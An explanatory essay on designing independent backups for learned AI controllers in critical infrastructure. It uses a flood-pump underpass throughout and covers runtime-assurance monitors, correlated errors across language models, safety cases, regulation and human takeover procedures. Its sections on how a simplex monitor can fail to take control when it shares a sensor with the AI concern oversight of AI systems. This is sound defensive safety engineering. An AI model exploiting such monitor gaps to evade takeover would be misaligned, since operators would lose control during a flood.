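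Suppose the arm keeps traffic out in nine floods out of ten. With its own float switch, it would reduce the frequency of a flooded, open road from 0.0001 to 0.00001 a year. If it shared the backup pump's float switch to save buying a second cheap one, and that switch caused half of the backup's failures, the frequency would be 0.000055 a year, more than five times as high.

### Where to put a second control centre

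Research on power grid control has found that distance alone doesn't make a backup site independent. A grid's control servers, which are conventional automation, collect readings from power stations and substations and send commands back. Many utilities keep a second control centre in case they lose the first.

For their 2022 paper *Data-Centric Analysis of Compound Threats to Critical Infrastructure Control Systems*, Bommareddy, Gilby and colleagues simulated a Category 2 hurricane on the Hawaiian island of Oahu 1,000 times. They assumed that a site fails when the water is more than half a metre deep, a typical height for switches. The main control centre in Honolulu flooded in 9.5% of the simulations. They had put the backup centre at Waiau, which is central and has good network connections, and it flooded every time the main centre did.

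The backup centre failed whenever the first centre did, so its conditional probability of failure was 1. The study compared five designs, from one centre with two servers to three sites with 18 servers between them, and all five failed in the same 9.5% of hurricanes. The researchers then moved the backup centre to Kahe, the site the simulated hurricane affected least. Kahe never flooded when Honolulu did, so the two-centre designs could always recover after some minutes, and the three-site design kept running without a break.

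They also studied attacks on the computers after the hurricane. An attacker who took over one server could make the two ordinary designs send wrong commands in every hurricane that left servers running. The other three designs run six servers at each site and outvote a single bad one. Placing a site at Kahe solves the problem of the hurricane, but an attacker can still cut a whole site off from the network. If Honolulu has flooded and the attacker cuts off Kahe, every design fails, because even the three-site design needs two of its sites.

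In 2024, Bommareddy, Khan and colleagues published a larger study, *Tolerating Compound Threats in Critical Infrastructure Control Systems*, which examined ten hurricanes on Oahu and an extreme storm in Florida. They concluded that no existing design copes adequately with a hurricane followed by an attack, and that attack-tolerant servers and well-chosen sites are "necessary, but not sufficient".

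Ten of the 18 servers must agree before they act, so that a few bad ones can't take control. If two of the three sites are lost, the remaining six servers can't act, even if they all work perfectly. The researchers' additional remedy is a separate channel for instructing the surviving site to continue as an independent group of six. This restores service after outages that would otherwise last until somebody repaired a site. In the talk *Intrusion-Tolerant Power Grid Infrastructure*, Babay, one of the researchers, adds that a fixed design becomes extremely expensive if it has to survive the loss of several sites, and suggests that a mobile control centre might help.

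The simulations cover floods at the control sites, and the 2022 study explicitly leaves out damage to power lines and substations. The half-metre threshold is also cruder than a fragility curve. For Florida, the researchers assumed that one storm hits the whole state, which they call a worst case. The percentages may therefore be inaccurate, but the method is easy to copy. An engineer runs both sites through the same simulated storms and counts how often they fail together.

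### Runtime assurance

The existing float switch already overrides the controller when the water is high. Runtime assurance extends this idea. In its best-known form, the simplex architecture, a simple controller can take over from a complicated one that nobody can fully verify. *GURU* (2026) traces the pattern to work by Sha in 2001 and lists later uses in aircraft flight control and spacecraft.

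The simplex architecture has three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies this design to learned systems. At the underpass, the three parts would work as follows.

1. The learned controller runs the pumps and saves electricity as it sees fit.
2. Several times a second, the monitor compares the water level with a switching level.
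3. If the water reaches that level, the monitor disconnects the learned controller and the safe controller takes over. It has one rule, which is to run every pump.
4. The monitor returns control only when the water has dropped well below the switching level. Otherwise the two controllers might alternate every few seconds and wear out the motors.

The switching level has to be low enough for the safe controller to succeed from there. Suppose the pumps take a time $t_{\text{start}}$ to start and the peak of the storm lasts another $t_{\text{peak}}$. With inflow $Q_{\text{in}}$, pumping capacity $Q_{\text{pump}}$ and sump area $A$, the switching level must lie below the road by at least

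$$\frac{Q_{\text{in}}\,t_{\text{start}} + (Q_{\text{in}} - Q_{\text{pump}})\,t_{\text{peak}}}{A}$$

as long as the inflow exceeds the capacity. Take an inflow of 0.12 cubic metres a second, a capacity of 0.10, a sump of 20 square metres, one minute to start and a further ten minutes of peak rain. The water then rises 36 centimetres before the pumps start and 60 centimetres afterwards, so the monitor has to switch 96 centimetres below the road. In a sump 2.5 metres deep, the learned controller can use only the lowest 1.54 metres.

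The main drawback of this architecture is that the learned controller is allowed to run only in conditions from which the safe one can still recover, so a weak safe controller also restricts the learned one. If the pumps could move 0.12 cubic metres a second, the switching level could be 60 centimetres higher. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, reduce this restriction for mobile robots by preparing several safe controllers and choosing among them according to the situation. In their tests with injected faults, the system remained safe with a controller that had learned by imitation. An underpass could similarly allow a higher switching level in dry weather, but its safety would then also depend on a correct rain reading.

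Runtime enforcement is attractive for learned systems because the engineer does not have to predict everything the controller might do. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it because neither testing nor verification before deployment can guarantee that the system will behave only in ways people anticipated.

None of this works if the monitor receives the wrong water level. Suppose the monitor and the learned controller read the same sensor, and flood water gets into its connector and freezes the reading at 0.8 metres. The learned controller leaves the pumps off because the reading suggests the sump has plenty of room. Because 0.8 is below 1.54, the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge, and the safe controller never starts even though it is working perfectly.

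A silted sensor, which accounts for controller failures in 3% of storms, has the same effect. If the monitor reads that sensor, it misses all of these failures:

| Backup | Both fail, per severe storm | Floods a year |
|---|---|---|
| Present float switch in the shared cabinet | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Monitor with separate power, shared level sensor | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| Monitor with separate power and its own float switch | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

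Replacing the old float switch with a modern monitor that uses the shared sensor would triple the risk. A second sensor of the same type would help with a loose connector, but silt could cover both sensors. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicates remain vulnerable to shared faults and favours different algorithms or types of sensor. A float and a pressure gauge can both fail in a storm, but silt that buries one may leave the other working.

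### Programs written independently

Just as different sensors may be better than identical ones, a different program may be a better backup than a second copy of the first. *GURU* describes this approach, called design diversity, as the established defence in nuclear plants against software faults shared by identical copies. How much protection it gives depends on how often the different programs fail together.

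In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave students at two universities the same specification for an anti-missile program and told them not to discuss it. Each of the 27 resulting programs had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran them all on a million random cases.

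Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Programs from different universities also shared faults, so separating the teams had not been enough to prevent this. Perhaps some parts of the problem were harder than others.

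One objection is that the programmers were students and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, but the program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application, and claimed only that diverse programs may help less than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that they are useless.

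Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently.

Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 cases for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. About two-thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. Ron and colleagues reasonably regard this as a practical gain. But if the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed on average in less than one case in a million, and voting would have reduced failures by a factor of several hundred instead of about three.

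Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but Knight and Leveson thought that ambiguity in the same document had played no part in the common faults they examined. Either explanation gives a designer reason to guard against errors in a shared description of the sump, because two teams working from it will both inherit its errors.

### Errors that AI models share

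Those experiments concern programs that AI agents wrote. If the backup is a second AI model, it also matters whether the two models make the same errors while running. The largest measurements of shared errors come from language models answering questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so buying the two best models on the market may bring less diversity than it seems to.

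Copies of a single model do worse. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies had to interpret a teammate's behaviour. Depending on the model, all three were wrong at the same time 3.5 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

More models help less and less. If $N$ models have an average error correlation of $\rho$, averaging their answers is worth about as much as averaging

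$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.285 among seven models, which makes them equivalent to about 2.6. Even this can be too hopeful for safety, where the danger is that all of them fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in a test were wrong on 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems, about 2.5 times the rate he had calculated from the correlations between pairs. This rests on only 17 problems, so the factor is uncertain, but no vote among those models could have solved any of the 17.

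A vote among models can be less accurate than the best of them alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others sometimes outvoted it.

Choosing models that differ more reduces shared errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by the patterns in their text and scored their shared errors on a scale where 0 means no more than chance. The average score was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different, which is about half as high but still above chance.

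None of these models controls a pump, so the figures should not be used to calculate the risk for one that does, but they are evidence against assuming that failures are independent. For the underpass, the engineer can try a range of assumptions. Suppose the second controller has its own power and, like the first, fails in 5% of severe storms.

| Backup for the learned controller | Fails when the first has failed | Floods a year |
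|---|---|---|
| Copy of the same model with the same readings | 1 | 0.005 |
| Different model, some shared errors | 0.33 | 0.0017 |
| Different model, fully independent | 0.05 | 0.00025 |
| Float switch with its own pump and generator | 0.02 | 0.0001 |

The float switch is a better backup than a second AI, even if the two AIs fail independently, because the switch is more reliable at this simple task. If the AIs share some errors, the second AI would be a worse backup than the one the station has now.

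A second AI is more useful for detecting errors. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 system that ran two programs for the wing flaps and disconnected itself if their outputs differed, because the crew could land safely without it. Swedish railways also ran two programs and turned the signals red if the outputs differed. At the underpass, a difference between the two models' outputs could start all the pumps. This method works only where a safe state exists, and it does not detect errors that both models make, because their outputs then match.

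### Staffing for the peak

People come last in the order because they depend on the most conditions: an alarm, time to respond, a passable road and recent practice. They are still indispensable for faults that nobody designed for, and the Dutch barrier's assessment depends on its repair crew. A designer who relies on people has to provide enough of them for the worst hour.

Suppose the remote staff for a fleet of vehicles can answer 40 requests a minute, which is ample on a normal day. In a blackout, 60 arrive every minute. The queue grows by 20 a minute, so after 15 minutes 300 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 300 ÷ 40 = 7.5 minutes. If requests keep arriving at this rate for an hour, the wait reaches 30 minutes. The San Francisco backlog of December 2025 came from such a spike in requests.

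In general, if $\lambda$ requests arrive each minute and staff can answer $\mu$, the wait after $T$ minutes is

$$w = \frac{(\lambda - \mu)\,T}{\mu}$$

and keeping it below a chosen limit $w$ requires

$$\mu \ge \frac{\lambda T}{T + w}$$

The limit on how long a vehicle waits for an answer should come from the time margin. For a 15-minute peak, a five-minute limit requires 45 answers a minute, and a one-minute limit requires about 56. If each person answers two a minute, that means 23 or 29 people instead of 20. These are minimums, because real requests arrive in bursts and vehicles that get no answer may ask again.

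Most of the people needed to answer requests from AI systems in an emergency would have nothing to do on a normal day, and paying them is the main cost of human backup. Reducing the number of requests is often cheaper, for example by letting a vehicle leave the traffic lane without human approval.

The technician at the underpass has a similar problem. If one technician covers sixty stations and each controller fails in 5% of severe storms, an average of three will fail per storm. If the failures were independent, more than seven would occur in only about one storm in a hundred. But copies of one model do not fail independently, and a bad storm may make most of them fail at once. A separate float switch and pump at every station would then help much more than a second technician.

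The technician also needs an alarm that doesn't depend on the controller. Each station could send an "all is well" signal every few minutes from a battery-powered transmitter connected to the backup's float switch, and the control room would treat silence as an alarm. But a mobile network failure would silence every station at once, so the technician also needs a list, prepared in advance, of which underpasses to visit first.

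Finally, the hand switch has to work for whoever arrives. Computer security often locks a system when something looks wrong, but manual overrides on physical equipment may need to stay available. Help Net Security's *The checklist problem behind critical infrastructure cyber safety* reports cases in which a control that complied with security rules created the hazard. A switch that requires a network login would be useless in a blackout. A switch in a raised box that turns with a metal key works without power, but somebody has to make sure every technician on call carries the key.

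## Approving the system and running it through an event

Once the underpass has a backup with its own pump, float switch and generator, someone, perhaps the owner, a regulator or an insurer, has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to let the learned controller run the station. Staff then need a procedure to follow when a storm comes.

### How much risk is acceptable

Many safety authorities start from a numerical limit. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as roughly the most that an industrial activity should impose on a member of the public, and 1 in a million as very low. Suppose one flood in five at the underpass kills a driver, and 5,000 people use the road regularly. With the original station, which has everything in one cabinet and is the worst design in the comparison, the underpass floods 0.006 times a year, including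 the effect of power cuts. Each regular driver's risk of dying there is then about 1 in 4 million a year, well within the limit.

Limits on individual risk suit people who live or work beside a hazard, but they don't work well for a rare event whose risk is spread over thousands of people. A city with sixty such stations should expect about one death every 14 years, and because the stations run copies of one model, several people might die on the same night. The owner therefore also needs a limit on how often the event happens, for example that a flooded road stays open to traffic at most once in 10,000 years at each station.

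British law also requires the owner to reduce the risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose the backup pump with its generator costs €150,000, the barrier arm costs €40,000, and both last 30 years. The engineer values preventing a death at €2 million and triples that figure to allow for gross disproportion.

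| Measure | Flooded, open road, times a year | Most the owner should have to pay | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup pump, bought first | 0.006 → 0.0002 | €209,000 | €150,000 |
| Arm, added to the pump | 0.0002 → 0.00002 | €6,500 | €40,000 |
| Arm, bought first | 0.006 → 0.0006 | €194,000 | €40,000 |
| Backup pump, added to the arm | 0.0006 → 0.00002 | €21,000 | €150,000 |

Either measure is worth its price if the owner buys it first, but the second is then too expensive to be required. An owner who wants to spend little will buy the arm first and can justify stopping there. However, only the two together meet the limit of once in 10,000 years, which is a good reason to have a limit as well as a cost test. The case for the arm also depends on it keeping traffic out in nine floods out of ten, which nobody has measured.

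The owner should also compare the learned controller with what the station would use without it. The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States note in a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024), that engineering standards call for technology as simple as possible, so that engineers can understand how it fails. CISA likewise tells operators to check whether an established technology would do the job before considering AI.

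At the underpass, the alternative is a fixed rule that starts the pumps at a set water level. Suppose the rule fails in 2% of severe storms and the learned controller in 5%. With the separate backup in place for both, and excluding power cuts, the learned controller adds 0.00006 floods a year. At the same prices, this added risk costs about €72 a year, so a controller that saves €500 of electricity a year passes. If its failure probability were 22%, the upper bound from twelve storms without a failure, the added risk would cost €480 a year, leaving a net benefit of only about €20.

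The comparison has to use the same hazard for both systems and include effects elsewhere in the plant. The nuclear regulators describe an AI that makes a seemingly harmless recommendation to reduce maintenance on a power station's turbine. If the turbine then trips more often, the reactor shuts down each time and its protection systems face more demands. In the basic relation, such an AI raises the frequency of the hazard while the failure probability of each protection stays the same. The comparison can also favour AI. A robot that handles radioactive material in a sealed glove box may occasionally damage the box, but the workers it replaces receive less radiation.

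### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. It divides this claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

The top claim has to be about harm. Khlaaf criticises AI developers for treating a system as safe when it does what they intended, because a system can meet its specification and still cause harm. "The controller keeps the road dry using little electricity" is a product requirement, whereas "The controller never leaves the pumps off when the water is less than a metre below the road" is a safety requirement, which a tester can try to violate.

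Experts disagree about how much the safety argument may rely on the AI. The nuclear regulators wrote in 2024 that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. That seems too strong for a pump controller, since a count of storms does set a loose upper bound on that probability. The regulators suggest getting assurance from the design around the AI instead, and the arithmetic supports this approach.

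Suppose the station has both the separate backup, which fails one time in 50, and the arm. If $p$ is the controller's failure probability in a severe storm and one such storm in twenty cuts the power, the limit of once in 10,000 years requires

$$0.1 \times (0.95p + 0.05) \times 0.02 \times 0.1 \le 0.0001$$

which gives $p \le 0.47$. The controller could fail in almost half of severe storms and the station would still meet its limit. The twelve clean storms already come close to supporting that claim, though it would still need replays and simulations, because few of them will have been severe. The supplier's claim of 0.1% becomes unnecessary. In exchange, the argument now depends on the float switch, the generator and the arm failing separately, so most of the testing should go there.

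A reviewer who receives such a case can put these questions to it:

- Does each failure probability come from the hazard or from ordinary days?
- What single thing, such as one cabinet, one forecast or one technician, could disable the AI and a backup together? Who went to the site and looked?
- How many separate storms does the evidence cover, as opposed to stations, hours or simulation runs?
- What is the safe state in each hazard, and in each pair of hazards that tend to arrive together?
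- If the AI's output is plausible but wrong, which independent reading would reveal it?
- How long did staff take to bring the system under control in the last drill, and how does that compare with the time margin?
- Does the AI place extra demands on some other protection?
- Which version of the model do the tests cover, and who is able to change it?
- What result would make the owner withdraw the case?

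The last question is often the most revealing. An owner who cannot name any such result probably doesn't intend to look for one.

### What the rules ask for

The EU AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, these include AI intended as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Flood defence and drainage are not on the list. The underpass system might qualify under road traffic, though lawyers could dispute whether draining a road is part of operating traffic. A learned system at the Maeslant barrier might not count as high-risk.

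SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* says the European Commission would count a system as a safety component if its purpose is to reduce a danger or if its failure would endanger health, safety or property. The pump controller fits the second description, even if its makers sold it only to save electricity. But a system has to meet several conditions at once, which McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls a narrow gateway. The Commission's interpretation comes from its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026), which state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

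These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to National Law Review (2026), an amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved the date for infrastructure systems to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Leaseurope (2026) gives both dates.

The Act comes close to requiring an analysis of AI failure during an external hazard, though it does not do so specifically. Article 9 requires the provider to analyse reasonably foreseeable risks and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, which it does not quantify. Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to faults within them or in their environment, and mentions backups as one way to achieve this. A flood pump's foreseeable environment almost certainly includes floods. Sharma and Pursiainen add that the Act permits fully automated operation, provided that people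 can oversee the system and, where relevant, that it has built-in limits it cannot override.

In voluntary guidance from December 2025, CISA and its partners ask operators to set thresholds at which a plant reverts from AI to ordinary automation, to write down how staff would bypass or replace the AI, and to add AI failures to the plant's existing safety procedures. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. They also suggest that operators negotiate contracts that let them switch AI features off, and ask whether the product works without a constant connection to its maker. Both would matter in a storm. The agencies don't address what happens if the AI fails while a flood or a blackout is disabling the fallback. A plant could follow all the advice and still keep its AI and its manual controls in the same cabinet,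 where one flood could disable both.

The nuclear regulators say their paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. They classify AI uses by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does on its own. In the most demanding class, people can't check an output in the time available, so either the AI has to work or a more robust system has to take over if it fails. They warn of common-cause failure where several reactors use the same AI, and recommend diverse, separated layers of defence. One of their examples is a fire-detecting camera model that a plant moves from an auxiliary building to a room with safety equipment, where conditions may differ from those in training. But they don't specifically ask for an analysis of AI failure during an external hazard. The NRC presents the paper as part of continuing work to align the regulators' approaches more closely, and no later joint paper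 seems to have replaced it.

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related control systems, comes closest to requiring an assessment of an AI failure that coincides with another emergency. It requires analysts to identify hazards in all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including fault conditions. However, its 2010 edition predates most present uses of machine learning, and advises against using AI to correct faults at all but the lowest of its four safety levels. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, describes options for using AI in safety functions and for placing conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment, but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC planned to add requirements in a technical specification, TS 22440, and anyone who relies on it should check which parts are in force. Sharma and Pursiainen describe TR 5469 and TS 8200, a companion document on handing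 control back to people, as dealing with safe performance and control in general, not with failure during a flood or a blackout.

An owner can therefore comply with most of these texts without calculating a coupled risk. The list of questions for reviewers covers more of that risk than any of the texts does.

### Restricting the AI before the storm

With the pumps off, the peak inflow used earlier would fill the empty sump in about seven minutes. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of the security of advanced AI in infrastructure, lists seven steps between an unsafe action by an AI and its containment: detecting the problem, checking the alert, interpreting it, passing it up, approving a response, carrying it out and confirming that it worked. The review mainly concerns attacks and large general-purpose models, but the steps apply here too, and no crew can complete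 them all in seven minutes. Staff therefore have to take over before the storm or leave the job to the automatic backup.

Switching the station from the learned controller to the fixed rule when the rain forecast predicts a severe storm can be worse than not switching at all. Suppose the forecast is right for 80% of severe storms and far too low for the rest. The learned controller uses the same forecast, so it fails much more often in the storms the forecast misses, and in those storms the station does not switch.

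| Severe storms | Share | Learned controller fails | Fixed rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast right | 80% | 1.25% | 2% |
| Forecast too low | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| All | 100% | 5% | 2% |

With the trigger, the fixed rule runs the pumps in the storms in the first row and the learned controller runs them in those in the second, so the station's main control fails in 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6% of severe storms, compared with 5% without the trigger. The trigger switches the AI off in the storms it would usually have handled and leaves it on in those where it is more likely to fail.

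An official alert has the same weakness if it is based on the same forecast. It can also come late, as it did in Atlanta, and it does not warn of a burst water main.

A reading taken at the site comes later than a forecast but doesn't depend on one. If a rain gauge on the slope or a float low in the sump caught 90% of the storms that the forecast missed, in time to act, main control would fail in only about 2.4% of severe storms. The fixed rule alone would fail in 2%, so the owner is accepting slightly more risk to save electricity.

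It is safer to require reasons for keeping the AI on than for switching it off. At the underpass, the learned controller might run only while the forecast is dry and less than an hour old, two different level sensors agree, the water is rising slowly and the mains supply is steady. If any of this information is missing, the fixed rule takes over. These conditions might suspend the AI on 60 days a year, which would lose about €80 of the €500 the AI saves. Each needless suspension harms a robotaxi company much more, because it loses fares and strands passengers, so the company has a stronger reason to wait for a firm warning.

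A written procedure for the station could look like this:

| When | What staff do | What they confirm before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the storm season | Stop all changes to the model; run the backup pump, generator and arm | Someone has watched each of them work |
| Storm possible within a day | Refuel the generator, clear the outlet, place technicians near the stations they will visit first | Each technician has the key and can reach the site |
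| Six hours ahead, or at once if site readings call for it | Switch the pumps to the fixed rule | The operator says aloud that the AI no longer has control, and the pumps start on a test |
| During the storm | Follow the level on a sensor the AI does not use | Nobody gives control back to the AI |
| After the storm | Inspect the station, then let the AI run without power over the pumps | A named person signs for its return |

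The nuclear regulators ask how control of any such system passes between the AI and a person, and when and how the AI gets it back. The third and last rows give the answers. Without an answer to the second question, an operator may return control to the AI in the middle of a storm just because the water has dropped for ten minutes.

### Drills, restart and new versions

People who rarely run the station by hand will be slow when they have to. The comparison of crews for the Maeslant barrier suggested that training can matter a great deal. CISA recommends training staff to check an AI against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or their own senses. At the underpass, a depth scale painted on the sump wall would let a technician with a torch check every electronic depth reading.

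In a useful drill, somebody disconnects the AI without warning, preferably on a wet night, and times the crew from the first sign of trouble until the pumps run. Twenty such drills without a failure would put the crew's failure probability below about 14%, by the same rule as for storms. That limit applies only to drill conditions, with open roads and one station in trouble. Running the station on the fixed rule for a week each month would also keep the operators used to it and allow a broken fallback to be found in dry weather.

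After a flood, a cabinet that has been wet should be treated as suspect even if everything in it switches on, because corrosion can take time to cause a failure, as it did on the space station. Technicians open the cabinet, look for moisture on the connectors, clean the silt from the sensors and compare each level reading with the painted scale. If a reading doesn't match, they find out why before correcting it, because the sensor may still be moving, as happened at Taum Sauk.

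The AI then runs in "shadow mode", where it issues commands that nobody carries out, and the engineer compares them with the fixed rule's. The engineer also feeds it the recording of the latest storm. If the AI would have left the pumps off when they were needed, the engineer can use that storm as a test case without the station having flooded.

CISA tells operators to keep refining their models with new plant data, but the nuclear regulators warn that retraining can introduce new errors, and that earlier confirmation of performance can quickly become obsolete for a system that keeps changing. The second warning deserves more weight for equipment that faces its hazard a few times a year. The safety case has to include a judgement of how much the old version's record still counts after an update.

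The owner can limit the damage from a bad update by installing updates outside the storm season, keeping the old version ready to reinstall, and changing a few stations at a time. If ten of the sixty stations run the new version through their first storms, a fault in it can flood at most those ten. These precautions only work if the maker cannot change the model remotely. Thapa and colleagues add that a signed and traceable update proves where the software came from, but not that it behaves safely.

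### Who should decide in a crisis

Two reviews from 2026 argue for keeping AI within firm limits and people in charge. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four arrangements, in which the AI acts alone, acts while a person watches and can override it, waits for a person's approval, or works within goals and limits that people set. They would use the last in a crisis, because people can reinterpret an unfamiliar situation and improvise. Thapa and colleagues recommend restricting an AI's permissions and connections, requiring human approval for risky steps, and providing a way to undo those steps.

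The first argument against relying on people is that they perform worse under pressure. Sharma and Pursiainen themselves accept that stress narrows attention, reduces tolerance for complexity and increases misjudgements, though they cite earlier work for this and report no measurements. Thapa and colleagues warn that an AI can act faster than anyone can check it, so a person may have formal authority but no real control. Growing reliance on the AI makes this worse, and the nuclear regulators warn that people may stop monitoring a system that usually works.

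Actual events support both sides. The cosmonauts improvised a repair to the space station's computers, but they had days to do it. Waymo's remote staff in San Francisco answered late, which worsened the traffic jam. The fully automatic Maeslant barrier turned out to need repair crews. But these cases involve different machines and very different time margins, and neither review reports an experiment that gives people and a learned system the same task under the same stress.

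A small calculation shows what such an experiment would have to measure. Suppose an AI gives the wrong command in a share $a$ of critical decisions. An operator corrects a share $c$ of the wrong commands but also overrides a share $w$ of the right ones. The share of wrong decisions is then

$$a(1-c) + (1-a)w$$

A calm operator might correct half the AI's errors and override one right command in twenty. A stressed one might correct 30% and override 15%. (These figures are invented.)

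| Type of event | AI alone | With a calm operator | With a stressed operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, AI wrong in 5% | 5% | 7% | 18% |
| Unfamiliar, AI wrong in 30% | 30% | 19% | 32% |

The calm operator makes things slightly worse in a familiar storm and much better in a strange one, as advocates of human command would predict. The stressed operator makes things worse in both. The dispute therefore depends less on whether people are generally better than machines than on how much stress changes $c$ and $w$ for a particular crew, which a drill can begin to measure.

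The designer can also make wrong overrides less harmful. Starting the pumps unnecessarily in a storm wastes some electricity, but stopping them wrongly may cause someone to drown. The station can therefore let anyone start the pumps or lower the arm at once, but require a second person's agreement to stop the pumps in a storm or raise the arm. Most mistakes by a frightened operator will then do little harm. Staff need a separate instruction for a petrol spill, when starting the pumps is the dangerous mistake. They must close the road before deciding about the pumps.

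The same distinction shows a weakness in Sharma and Pursiainen's proposal that humans approve every high-consequence decision. When a sump fills in seven minutes, waiting for approval is itself a high-consequence decision. The system should take protective actions unless someone stops it, and need human approval only for actions that remove protection. Reopening the road after a flood, for instance, can wait until a technician has walked down the slope and looked.
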